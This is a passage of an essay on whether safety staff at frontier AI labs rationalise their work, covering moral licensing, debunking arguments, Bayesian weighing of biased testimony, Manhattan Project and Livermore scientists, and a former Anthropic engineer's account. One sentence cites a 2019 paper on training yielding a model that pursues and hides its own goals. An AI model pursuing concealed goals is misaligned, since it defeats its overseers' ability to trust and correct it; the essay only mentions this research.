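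Similarly, people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less of their income for tax. This is one of the few licensing results that held up when Donnelly and colleagues repeated it.

But a charitable employer doesn't always get worse work. List and two other economists hired 170 people for data entry, and told some prospective applicants that the work would benefit underprivileged children. That attracted more applicants, and the people who took those jobs worked faster and for longer. Most safety staff chose their employer partly for its mission, so they are more like these recruits than like workers who heard about a donation while transcribing images.

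List and Momeni's workers also cheated the employer who had done the good deed, whereas the worry about labs is that staff will be too lenient towards their employer at everyone else's expense. Feeling virtuous might lead to both, but the experiment shows only that it may make people less scrupulous towards the company.

### When safety work really does offset the harm

A safety researcher who accepts some harm from her job because her research does more good isn't necessarily licensing herself. Suppose her research removes 5 units of risk, and her presence adds 2 by making the company look responsible. If she can't do the research without adding the 2, she can reasonably accept them in order to remove the 5.

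Now suppose that a manager wants to drop a test, which would add 1 unit of risk, and that she could stop him by objecting. If she keeps quiet because she has already done so much good, she still leaves the world 2 units safer, but she would have left it 3 units safer by objecting. The good a person does excuses only the harm she had to accept in order to do it, and keeping quiet achieved nothing. Similarly, a surgeon who saves a life in the morning isn't entitled to be careless in the afternoon, even if she saves more patients than she harms.

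A researcher can ask herself whether she would object to something her lab is doing if she had done no useful work that week. If she would, having done useful work is not a reason to stay silent.

### What licensing would look like among safety staff

Nobody has published a test of moral licensing on staff at AI companies. Most moral licensing experiments measured whether people did something wrong themselves, not whether they tolerated wrongdoing by an employer. A 2010 study by Daniel Effron and Monin, described by Ferguson and colleagues, came closer by asking people to judge someone with a good record. Participants were more forgiving when the later act was ambiguous or unrelated to the earlier good one, but they condemned a blatant breach of the same principle as hypocrisy. Staff might therefore excuse a lab with a good safety record for shortening a test, but not for secretly releasing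 a model that had failed one.

If doing safety work makes people more lenient, a researcher should judge her company's doubtful decisions more kindly after a productive day than after a day of paperwork. If the effect comes from moral credits, her leniency should extend to matters unrelated to safety, such as how the company treats its contractors. If it comes from moral credentials, she should be more lenient only about ambiguous safety decisions. If the theory is false, her judgments shouldn't depend on the kind of day she had, and if good work makes people more consistent, she should be stricter after a productive day.

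An experimenter could ask half of a lab's safety staff to describe their most useful work of the week and the other half to describe their commute, then have everyone judge the same invented release decisions. The experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Questioning the same people many times, after good days and bad ones, would be more practical. Some of them should answer in front of colleagues, since an anonymous survey could miss an effect that appears only when people are watched.

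Checking whether the hardest-working safety researchers are the most lenient towards their lab wouldn't show whether safety work makes people lenient. In a separate analysis of 132 results, Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had done something bad were more inclined to do good afterwards, with an average effect of 0.27. A researcher who feels guilty about her employer may therefore work harder on safety while still being critical of the lab.

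### What it would look like in a company

A company's executives may feel that employing a large safety team entitles them to take risks. Nealon (2013) reports a study by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong, who found that firms with a record of socially responsible conduct were more likely to act irresponsibly later. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to appear moral. Enron is a common example in this literature because its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed in scandal. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* treats his giving as moral credit that he later used to justify misconduct. But a company that expects trouble may also give money away to protect its reputation, without its executives feeling that the giving entitles them to misbehave.

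A lab could also take more risk because its safety team has succeeded, as a driver may go faster with better brakes. Suppose the team cuts the risk of a release from 10 units to 6, and managers respond by skipping a month of tests, which adds 3. The total is 9, so the release is still safer than it would have been without the team. If they skip more tests and add 5, the total is 11, and the release is riskier than it would have been without the team. The first trade may be defensible if managers have measured both changes in risk, but if they have measured neither, they are guessing that the release is still safer.

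Licensing predicts that executives will take more risk after hiring a safety team or announcing a new commitment, even before anyone has produced a useful result. It also predicts that they will tend to mention the company's safety spending and headcount when they approve a doubtful release. If they aren't licensing themselves, their decisions should depend on what the team finds, and a bad test result should delay a release just as long however much the company spent on safety that year.

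Outsiders can see when a lab announces a safety measure and roughly how long it tests its next model, but there are too few labs and major releases to conclude much from this. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could learn more if they can read the reasons executives recorded before each release.

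## Whether being paid to hold a belief counts against it

Dissonance, money and perhaps moral licensing all give a safety researcher motives to think well of her job. Critics of the labs often treat such motives as grounds for dismissing what she says. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has no connection with its truth. Applied to a lab employee, it runs roughly like this:

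1. She believes that her work at the lab does good.
2. She gains from believing it.
3. People who gain from a belief tend to weigh the evidence in its favour.
4. So she would probably believe it even if her work did no good.
5. So the fact that she believes it says little about whether her work does good.
6. So her belief deserves less trust than that of an equally informed person who gains nothing from it.

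Strictly speaking, the lab pays a safety researcher to do research, not to believe in it. A colleague who thinks the research is pointless gets the same salary if he does it well. Believing that the research is worthwhile lets her enjoy the salary with a clear conscience. The philosopher Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, gives the example of a billionaire who thinks that income tax is theft. He could campaign for lower taxes without believing this, but he is more comfortable if he thinks justice is on his side.

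The argument is weakest when it moves from a general tendency to this particular employee. Experiments show that stakes shift people's judgment, but not how far they have shifted hers, and she may have good evidence that her research helped. The argument also fails if she gives reasons that other people can examine, because they then don't need to rely on her belief. The equally informed person with nothing to gain may not exist, because people with no stake in a lab usually know much less about it.

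### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists would be foolish to reject the structure because it came from a daydream. Someone who says "Anthropic pays her, so her research does no good" makes the same mistake, since companies often pay people to do useful things.

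But the origin of a belief does matter to someone who has little else to go on. If you learn that a thermometer reading 20°C has a stuck needle, you lose your reason to believe the reading but gain no evidence that it is wrong. Philosophers call this undercutting. Similarly, if an employee would have praised her lab whatever it was like, her praise isn't evidence about the lab, and her listeners should go back to what they thought before she spoke. Worsnip therefore sees nothing fallacious in asking about people's motives.

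### Which causes should worry people

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth, and most of them are harmless. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) points out that he wouldn't know that the philosopher David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy. His choice of subject has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it gives him no reason to doubt the date. Other causes also justify the belief, as when White thinks a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen.

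White suspected that when such causes seem threatening, the real threat is that other sensible people disagree. He compared a dispute in which opinions are scattered at random with one in which they follow people's backgrounds or interests, and thought the pattern itself gave nobody an extra reason for doubt. Worsnip disagrees. When opinions follow interests, unbiased reasoning could have happened to lead each person to the view that suited them, but motivated reasoning is so common that it is usually the better explanation.

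Another explanation, in the case of lab staff, is that people tend to join companies whose plans they already believe in. Staff and critics could then each hold views that match their interests without anyone having reasoned badly.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a case that selection of this kind can't explain. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while Harvard students, who knew the same arguments, tended to reject it. Cohen had no reason to think Oxford was the better place to find the truth, so Vavova argues he should have become less confident.

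Her rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that they can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led them to it. In her main example, participants in an experiment read some data and conclude that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenter then reveals that hidden messages in a video had primed half of them to read the data that way. A participant can't reason that because pets do help, she must be in the half that wasn't primed. She should become less confident even if she was in that half. The experimenter needn't worry that she was primed herself, because she has no evidence that she was, even though anyone might have been at some time.

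A safety researcher's position is somewhere between the participant's and the experimenter's. She knows which way her stake would push her, but nobody can tell her how likely it is that it did. She can't reassure herself, under Vavova's rule, by insisting that her work is valuable. If she reached the same view at a university, when she had no prospect of a lab job, she could cite that, because that evidence doesn't depend on the view being right.

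### Why desire is worse than accident

An accident such as Cohen's choice of university may lead someone towards the truth as easily as away from it, whereas a desire to believe something pushes them towards that belief whatever the evidence. Worsnip adds that rereading the arguments is a poor remedy, because the desire will affect the second reading too.

White conceded that people should worry if they learned that a coin toss inside their heads had settled a moral opinion, but he thought this was because they wouldn't have been reasoning at all. Worsnip changes the example so that the coin makes a person look for the best available arguments for one side. She now reasons carefully, but her conclusion seems just as suspect. Something similar happens to the competitive debaters who come to believe the side that chance assigned them.

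Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures also replied to White, in 2015. According to Worsnip, they think that evidence of bias can undercut a person's justification for holding a belief the way she does, but doesn't show that her evidence fails to support it. A researcher could therefore be wrong to trust her own conviction that her lab is careful, even if the lab's published record would convince a neutral reader.

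Other philosophers think only the evidence about the original question matters. Ronald Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can count herself lucky that her upbringing led her to it. Eyal Tal argues that people can ignore evidence of their own bias, because if a belief fits the rest of the evidence, the suggestion of bias is misleading, and if it doesn't, they should already have given the belief up. Worsnip replies that people can't safely ignore the suggestion unless they can tell whether their belief fits the rest of the evidence, and biased people can't. His reply is convincing, but it supports only some loss of confidence, and he doesn't say how much.

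People can have motives for their views on this question too. Worsnip imagines a religious philosopher who argues that the origins of a belief don't matter, a view that protects her faith. A lab employee has a similar motive to agree with Dworkin, and a critic of the labs has one to agree with Worsnip.

### How much a biased witness's word is worth

Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what people believe comes from what others tell them. Outsiders can inspect little of what happens in a frontier lab, so when an employee says her work does good, they need to know how much to change their minds. That depends on how much more likely she is to say it if it is true than if it is false.

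Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher's work is beneficial. Staff in her position would call their work beneficial 90% of the time when it is and 70% of the time when it isn't. When this researcher says that her work is beneficial, the chance that she is right becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56%

The same calculation works for other speakers. All the figures here are invented.

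| What the outsider hears | Chance of hearing it if the work does good | Chance of hearing it if it doesn't | New chance that the work does good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee says her work does good | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| The same employee won't say so | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| A neutral expert who knows the work praises it | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| A neutral outsider who knows little praises it | 55% | 45% | 55% |

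The employee's stake makes her praise nearly worthless, but it doesn't make it evidence that she is doing harm. Someone who had taken her for a neutral expert, and so had reached 90% confidence, should drop to 56% on learning about her shares. But a well-paid employee's liking her job gives someone who started at 50% no reason to go lower. In this example she is even a slightly better witness than the neutral outsider, because her knowledge makes up for her bias.

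Weak evidence can also add up. If ten employees judged their shared project independently and all said it does good, the chance that it does would rise from 50% to about 92%. But colleagues attend the same meetings, hear the same arguments and own shares in the same company, so ten of their opinions may be little more evidence than one.

### When staff speak against their employer

An admission that goes against the speaker's interest can be much stronger evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has no adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. A senior safety researcher would say publicly that it had none 30% of the time if that were true, and 3% of the time if it were false. When she says it, the outsider's estimate should rise to

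(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 91%

Hubinger made such an admission about Anthropic weeks before its stock market listing, and Marks made a broader one about all AI developers. Their statements deserve much more weight than an employee's general assurance that the company is careful.

The admission may deserve less weight than the calculation suggests, though, because it may have done Hubinger and Amodei less harm than it seems. Hubinger kept his job, and Amodei had already told the public how worried he was. Safety researchers often admire candour, and the lack of a plan makes their own research look more necessary. If a researcher would make the admission 15% of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise the outsider's estimate only to 67%.

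How much the admission tells outsiders also depends on how they came to hear it. If 100 researchers each had a 3% chance of making it falsely, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. An outsider who waits for someone at a lab to say something alarming will therefore eventually hear it, even if it isn't true. Counting the admissions would be more informative in this example, since about 30 researchers should make one if there is no plan and about three if there is. This objection is weaker against Hubinger, because his job makes him one of the first people an outsider would have asked.

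His position lets him see Anthropic's plans, including whether his colleagues have a method for controlling superintelligence. It gives him less of an advantage over well-informed outsiders in estimating the risk of extinction, which depends on events that nobody has seen.

### Agreement without anyone changing their mind

Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 60 think it does good and 40 think it does harm. If 30 of the 40 leave, the share who think it does good rises from 60% to 86% (60 of the remaining 70), although nobody has changed their mind. If the lab then fills the vacancies with 30 people who think it does good, the share reaches 90%.

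Self-serving bias can add to this. If, before any hiring, five of the ten remaining doubters changed their minds because agreeing was more comfortable, 65 of the 70 staff (93%) would think the lab did good. Only five would have deceived themselves, but a critic who saw only the 93% might conclude that most of the staff had.

The 30 who left all agree with one another, but their agreement is no better as evidence, because they left over their belief that the lab did harm. An outsider who wanted the staff's judgment would have to ask all 100 original employees. A researcher inside the lab can also overlook those who left when she finds it reassuring that nearly everyone in the office agrees with her.

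### Whether extinction warnings are marketing

Sceptics cast doubt on the warnings themselves by pointing to a commercial motive. Huamani reports that some think companies talk about the threat to humanity to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon said his fears were not a "marketing stunt". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing before the listing.

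If the post damaged Anthropic, he was speaking against his interest and deserves more trust. If it helped to sell shares, he deserves less, because he might have written it whether or not he believed it.

Warnings of extinction could help or hurt a lab. Investors may like a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity. But Axios compares the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, which is unlikely to help a lab's share price. A company that wanted to advertise the power of its technology could also have left out the admission that it had no plan for controlling that technology.

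Marketing also can't explain why people came to hold these views before they had anything to sell. Hubinger was lead author on a 2019 paper about how training could produce a model that pursues goals of its own and hides them, two years before Anthropic existed. Soares's institute has warned about superintelligence for much longer. Money may since have helped sustain these beliefs, but it didn't create them. This defends the belief that AI is dangerous, but not the belief that working at Anthropic reduces the danger, because nobody could have held that second belief before the company existed.

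The warnings could still be true even if a company did use them as marketing. Fire is a real danger, even though smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of it.

Critics of the labs have stakes of their own. Soares's institute depends on donors who share its alarm, and it would be awkward for him to decide that the danger was small. Marcus has long been known as a sceptic of the industry's claims. Bloggers have readers who expect a certain view, and former staff who resigned in public may find it embarrassing to change their minds. Critics usually have much less money at stake than lab employees do, but a reputation or loyalty to a side can be enough to bias people.

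If a critic would call Anthropic reckless whether or not it was, the accusation is weak evidence, but his concessions are stronger evidence. CA23's and Coxon's concessions about Anthropic's advantages over OpenAI are better evidence of its relative care than similar praise from people who own its shares.

### Arguments that don't depend on trust

When others can check an argument for themselves, the motives of the person making it don't matter. For example, the formula for when a careful lab does net good is equally valid whether an Anthropic shareholder or an opponent of the company presents it. Someone who wants to reject it has to find a mistake in the reasoning or dispute an assumption.

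The numbers that employees put into the formula are harder to check than the formula itself. Outsiders have some evidence of how careful each lab is, but they must also rely on the judgment of people who work there. Worsnip points out that motivated reasoning often produces sophisticated arguments without any obvious fallacy. It may give some considerations too much weight, and a critic will struggle to prove how much they deserve. A critic can therefore accept an employee's formula while putting less trust in her estimate of how much safer her lab is.

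The inside-influence argument often depends even more on trust, because a researcher may be describing events that only she and her colleagues saw. If she says her findings led the company to change how it trains its models, outsiders have to give her word less weight because she has a stake in the company. They can judge most of her claim without considering that stake if the company publishes the findings and the change, and evaluators confirm them.

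## How nuclear weapons scientists justified staying

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the reason someone gives for staying is what keeps her there. Judging this is easier when the reason stops being true while the work continues, because anyone who depended on it should then leave or at least reconsider. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany had no large bomb project, but nearly all of these scientists carried on.

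### Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in February 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and tried to put the idea out of his mind. He says in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he worried German scientists might have fewer scruples. After Germany invaded Poland, he began working on a bomb in England. He reasoned that if Hitler's enemies also had the bomb, they could threaten to retaliate, and nobody would use it.

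Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. When he saw how much effort the bomb required even of the Americans, he concluded that Germany would probably lose the war before it could build one. He stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. By his account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans weren't working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

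In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat asks why other scientists who had joined because of Germany didn't leave too. Most often they told him they were curious whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others meant to wait until peace came, because the bomb might save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Still others agreed the project should have stopped, but feared taking a stand would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

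The physicists who waited for the test before speaking waited too long. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) explains that the committee advising the president recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible. It made this recommendation on 1 June 1945, and historians believe that President Truman made his decision the same day. Unlike Thomson's officials during the Vietnam War, these physicists had at least chosen an event after which they would speak, but the test took place on 16 July, more than six weeks after the decision.

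### What historians have corrected

Rotblat's list is one departing scientist's recollection, published forty years later and based partly on conversations long after the war. His account of his own exit is also incomplete. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British pushed Rotblat out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their old chief, a known Communist, which alarmed Groves. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat's wife and family were also trapped in Poland.

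Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, adds that Chadwick saw advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where the physics department needed rebuilding, so Rotblat had useful work to go to. For some years after the war he also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with other parts of his story. Brown still considers the departure "no less noble" for being more complicated.

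The news about Germany still seems to have been a real cause of Rotblat's departure. Groves's remark is a more dramatic explanation, but Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing it, as the historian Stan Norris points out in a comment under Wellerstein's post. A correspondent recalled in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that Rotblat had said the remark shocked him but the news about Germany made him leave. Still, he had worked for most of a year because of the small chance that Germany would find a shortcut, so he too had continued for a weaker reason after his original one began to fail.

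### Staying after Germany's defeat

Some scientists stayed without finding a new reason because they didn't notice that their original one no longer applied. The physicist Richard Feynman told the BBC that he had joined because of the German danger, and that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he was there. He called this immoral. Habit and a deadline were enough to keep him working. Cognitive dissonance can't explain why he stayed, since a person who doesn't notice a conflict has no discomfort to relieve.

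Robert Wilson, whose group Rotblat had worked in, recalled "a pretty intense discussion" at Los Alamos about why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won (Word and Silence, *Week of the Bomb Wednesday*, 2019). He had thought of the Nazis as the enemy, not particularly the Japanese. Wilson stayed, and later said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany was defeated.

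Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of their technical problems by then and had more time to talk. In June 1945 a committee there, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it in war. The contrast suggests that overworked people can put off a moral question without having to explain it away, although the two laboratories may have attracted different people.

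Other scientists at Los Alamos may not have known what Rotblat knew. Norris says Groves tried to limit news of the German project so that they would keep working. Ignorance of it can't explain why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

### Whether Japan was a genuine new reason

The United States had been at war with Japan since December 1941, before Los Alamos opened. Scientists who thought the war with Japan justified building the bomb could have said so from the start, and some probably did. A physicist who cited only Germany until its defeat, and then switched to Japan, looks more like someone who had decided to stay and needed a reason.

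But the facts had also changed. According to Rotblat, reports of Japan's cruelty to prisoners of war altered many people's views. By 1945 physicists had little doubt that the bomb would work, and the military expected enormous losses in an invasion of Japan planned for 1 November. Most of the work on the bomb was done. Suppose a physicist thought that ending the war with Japan sooner justified three more months of this work, but not two years. He could consistently have stayed for that reason in May 1945 even if he would not have joined for it in 1943.

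A new reason adopted just as the old one fails deserves suspicion, but it still has to be checked against what people knew at the time. In 1946 an official American survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Byers notes that historians still debate this, and a physicist deciding whether to stay in May 1945 couldn't have read the survey.

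Little changed for the officials in charge when Germany was no longer a threat. In May 1943, a military committee had already discussed a Japanese fleet as the first target. IEER's *Always the Target* describes this as early speculation, but Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when he saw the record decades later. In March 1945, Groves noted that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead". The scientists had assumed that their employer shared their reason for building the bomb. When that reason no longer applied, they could leave or find another reason to stay, but they had no grounds to expect the project to stop.

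### Gusterson at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied a later generation of weapons scientists, whose work had no obvious end. He had campaigned in San Francisco for a freeze on nuclear weapons until a school invited him to debate a bomb designer, whom he unexpectedly liked. In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, home to one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. In a 2008 interview with the antinuclear campaigner Caldicott, he said he lived there for two years, in three houses shared with laboratory staff. *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of his book *Nuclear Rites*, puts his stay at two and a half years.

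He couldn't go past the laboratory's cafeteria, so he joined its sports teams, went to local churches and interviewed people. The first scientist he met gave him the names of five colleagues, who gave him more names. A talk he gave in 2002 drew on more than 100 taped interviews, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed*. Finding people this way may have missed scientists with few friends at work, and scientists with serious doubts may not have wanted to discuss them. But few researchers have spent so long with people in such jobs.

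In a recorded talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson says that most of the scientists he got to know were liberals, not the right-wing Republicans he had expected, and that some had protested against the Vietnam War. When he asked why they had taken the job, they talked about the relaxed atmosphere, teamwork and superb equipment. They seldom mentioned politics, and none said they had really wanted to design nuclear weapons.

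Some scientists had worked out a moral reason before they started. Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, describes a Vietnam protester who finished graduate school when physicists had few jobs to choose from. He decided that conventional weapons kill people, whereas nuclear weapons save lives by deterring war, so he chose to work on nuclear weapons. That conclusion suited a man who needed work, but it was also a standard argument in Cold War strategy.

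Life at the laboratory then made the argument feel natural. Staff called a bomb a "device" and spoke of bodies being "carbonized", mild wording that Bandura counted as moral disengagement. Secrecy kept them from discussing their work even with their spouses. A leading designer spent about 18 months preparing a nuclear test, and when the bomb exploded as he had predicted, he felt he could control it. Gusterson argued that this feeling of control extended from the test to the whole system of deterrence. He writes, in passages quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, that the laboratory shaped its scientists' fears and excitements as well as their beliefs.

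Each scientist told Gusterson that he thought about the ethics of his work but that his colleagues didn't. Gusterson concluded that many of them did think about it but the laboratory gave them nowhere to discuss it. Donald King, an administrator who left and joined the antinuclear movement, believed that most employees had hardly considered the ethics. In a place where nobody raised the subject, he could easily have got that impression even if it was wrong.

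### Denial or sincere belief

The scientists told Gusterson that nobody would ever use their weapons and that they had no nightmares about nuclear war. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who opposed nuclear weapons, regarded this confidence as a form of denial, but Gusterson found people who had learned to believe sincerely in deterrence. His publisher, the University of California Press, describes many of the scientists as "deeply convinced of the morality of their work".

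A scientist who thinks his bomb will prevent a war and never explode in one has little conflict to relieve, which complicates the simple dissonance explanation. A dissonance theorist could reply that he feels no conflict because he successfully justified the work to himself years ago. Gusterson's interviews can't rule that out, because he mostly met people long after they had joined.

His own experience is better evidence against it. He arrived afraid of nuclear war and had bad dreams about it, but he told Dreifus that over time he absorbed the scientists' ease and the dreams stopped. He had no career of building bombs to defend. He also kept his political objections, and later told Caldicott that he thought countries could give up nuclear weapons. This is one man's account, and the Cold War ended during those years, which calmed many people who had never been to Livermore. Still, it suggests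 that living among people who aren't afraid can remove fear without self-justification.

Not everyone adapted. Gusterson compared three scientists who had seen bombs explode above ground. One found the sight impressive. Another had a heavy feeling and lasting misgivings. The third was so terrified that he wet himself, and he eventually stopped working on weapons. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review took this as a sign that designers have to suppress their sense of vulnerability. The reviewer also objected that Gusterson described how people form their beliefs without asking whether the beliefs are true.

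In *The genocidal mentality*, a review of a book on nuclear weapons and the people who make them, Bethe (1990) argues that psychology misses the main point and that politics probably mattered most, above all the race with Germany and the fear that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe had worked on the bomb himself, so he had an interest in that answer, but the political dangers were real.

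People can sincerely hold a belief that they have tested poorly. One designer told Gusterson that the United States had made no treaty commitment to end the arms race. Gusterson was so angry that he mailed him a copy of the treaty. Most people he met at the laboratories didn't know about the commitment. They weren't necessarily deceiving themselves, since none of their colleagues had a reason to bring it up. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that doesn't prove the scientists right about deterrence, because luck could also explain it.

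### When Livermore stopped needing tests

In the 1980s the Livermore laboratory insisted that it had to keep testing bombs to be sure that ageing weapons still worked. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person there who publicly disagreed. Testing stopped in 1992. According to Gusterson's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, one laboratory director offered at a 1993 meeting in Washington to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before.

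The government agreed, initially paying $4.5 billion a year for computer simulations and other experiments. Within a decade of calling nuclear tests essential, Livermore's managers and staff had agreed they could do without them. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that the change wasn't smooth, since older scientists tended to want real explosions and younger ones had more faith in simulation.

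Supercomputers and new experiments gave the staff new evidence, so they may have been right to change their minds. But the director made his offer, which depended on funding, before most of the new machines existed. While his employer was still fighting to keep nuclear tests, Kidder had said that the laboratories could do without them. His opinion was therefore stronger evidence than the later consensus, which formed after the laboratories had secured the money.

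### Where the comparison with AI labs breaks down

Hinton told the New York Times that when people asked how he could work on potentially dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, as saying that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He added that he no longer says this. His comparison with the atomic scientists concerns curiosity, which probably feels much the same in AI and weapons laboratories, though the two differ a good deal in other ways.

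The government controlled the Manhattan Project, decided how to use the bomb and enforced secrecy. Security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt them to reconsider. Coxon, by contrast, publicly explained his departure the day he announced it. Private AI companies also set their own pace, so their staff can press the people who decide how fast to build. On the other hand, no elected government has ordered these companies to build superintelligence, so a safety researcher can't tell herself that the state is responsible for it.

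Weapons scientists had good reasons to like their jobs, and a physicist writing in *At Peace With The Bomb* lists high pay, job security and generous pensions. But they had no shares in a weapons company that might make them rich, whereas many of Anthropic's staff hold shares in Anthropic.

Nuclear weapons scientists and AI safety staff differ most in what they expect from their work. Livermore's scientists thought their weapons would not be used and that building them made a catastrophe less likely. Hubinger fears that AI could kill everyone, and companies release their models for people to use. Learning to feel at ease with the work may explain why some AI researchers don't worry, but it can't explain why someone who says he is worried stays.

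The German threat was also unusually easy to check. Allied investigators entered Strasbourg in late 1944 and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Nobody can check as directly whether rival companies would keep building superintelligence if Anthropic stopped.

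## How former staff say their reasons changed

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and shared its distrust of other labs. He quit around the end of August 2026, had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere in the industry, and concluded that motivated reasoning had affected his judgment more than he had realised. Few former lab staff say this about themselves, although they often accuse their old employers of it.

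### Zarkesh on thinking badly of rivals

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for its researchers. Because he worked on capabilities, his reason for being there depended mostly on whether Anthropic as a whole did good, whereas a safety researcher can say that her own work lowers the risk even if her employer raises it.

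He thought it did. He believed, and still believes, that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted advanced AI to be built by people who understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. A Chinese account of the letter, 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), adds that he expected other companies to respect Anthropic more as its warnings came true, which would let it unite them around safety. Many of the warnings came true, but he thinks Anthropic has alienated the companies it hoped to lead.

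Zarkesh's doubts grew gradually, as he noticed how reluctant Anthropic was to do anything that might make it fall behind. He gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. One is the pledge to pause, which Anthropic dropped in 2026. The other is a decision, later reversed, to end an arrangement under which the company keeps no data from certain business customers. He doesn't explain why the reversal matters for safety, but stored records presumably make misuse easier to detect.

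He traces the problem to people's belief that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good. Keeping the company ahead then seems like a way of helping the world, and it "becomes easier to justify compromising on safety principles" to that end. But the argument holds only if the competitors really are worse, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them.

The arithmetic of the careful-lab argument supports him. Suppose a lab has a 25% chance of being first, carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it is, and adds 2 percentage points to everyone's risk by racing. An employee who puts the rivals' risk at 30% will think her lab lowers the total risk by half a point. If she lowers that estimate to 24% without changing her view of her own lab, she has to conclude that her lab raises the total by a point and that her job is harmful rather than helpful.

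Zarkesh thinks individuals feel this pressure as well as the company. He writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to think their work may do harm, and that he found this deeply unsettling himself. At Anthropic, he writes, "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions." Dissonance theory predicts that people will adjust beliefs of this kind, such as their opinion of rivals. His colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning but shared many of his biases, which made them harder for him to notice.

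He now doubts that Anthropic's effect on the world is good overall. He thinks the company has sped up the AI race by advancing the most capable models, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by giving Chinese companies strong models to copy through distillation (training one model on another's answers). He also thinks its hostile view of competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

He still praises the company's alignment research, its work with politicians on regulation, the precedents it has set for safety and transparency, and its efforts to make people aware of the dangers. He considers its recent sacrifices meaningful, including the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

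### Whether his new opinion is better than his old one

Zarkesh's main evidence that rivals deserve more trust is that OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses in late November. These figures measure how badly a model predicts text before it gets any further training, and labs guard them closely because they show how fast their models are improving. OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would publish theirs, and Zarkesh calls the decision "a true olive branch". Amodei's essay of more than 4,000 words gave it one approving sentence. Zarkesh found that extremely dismissive, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026).

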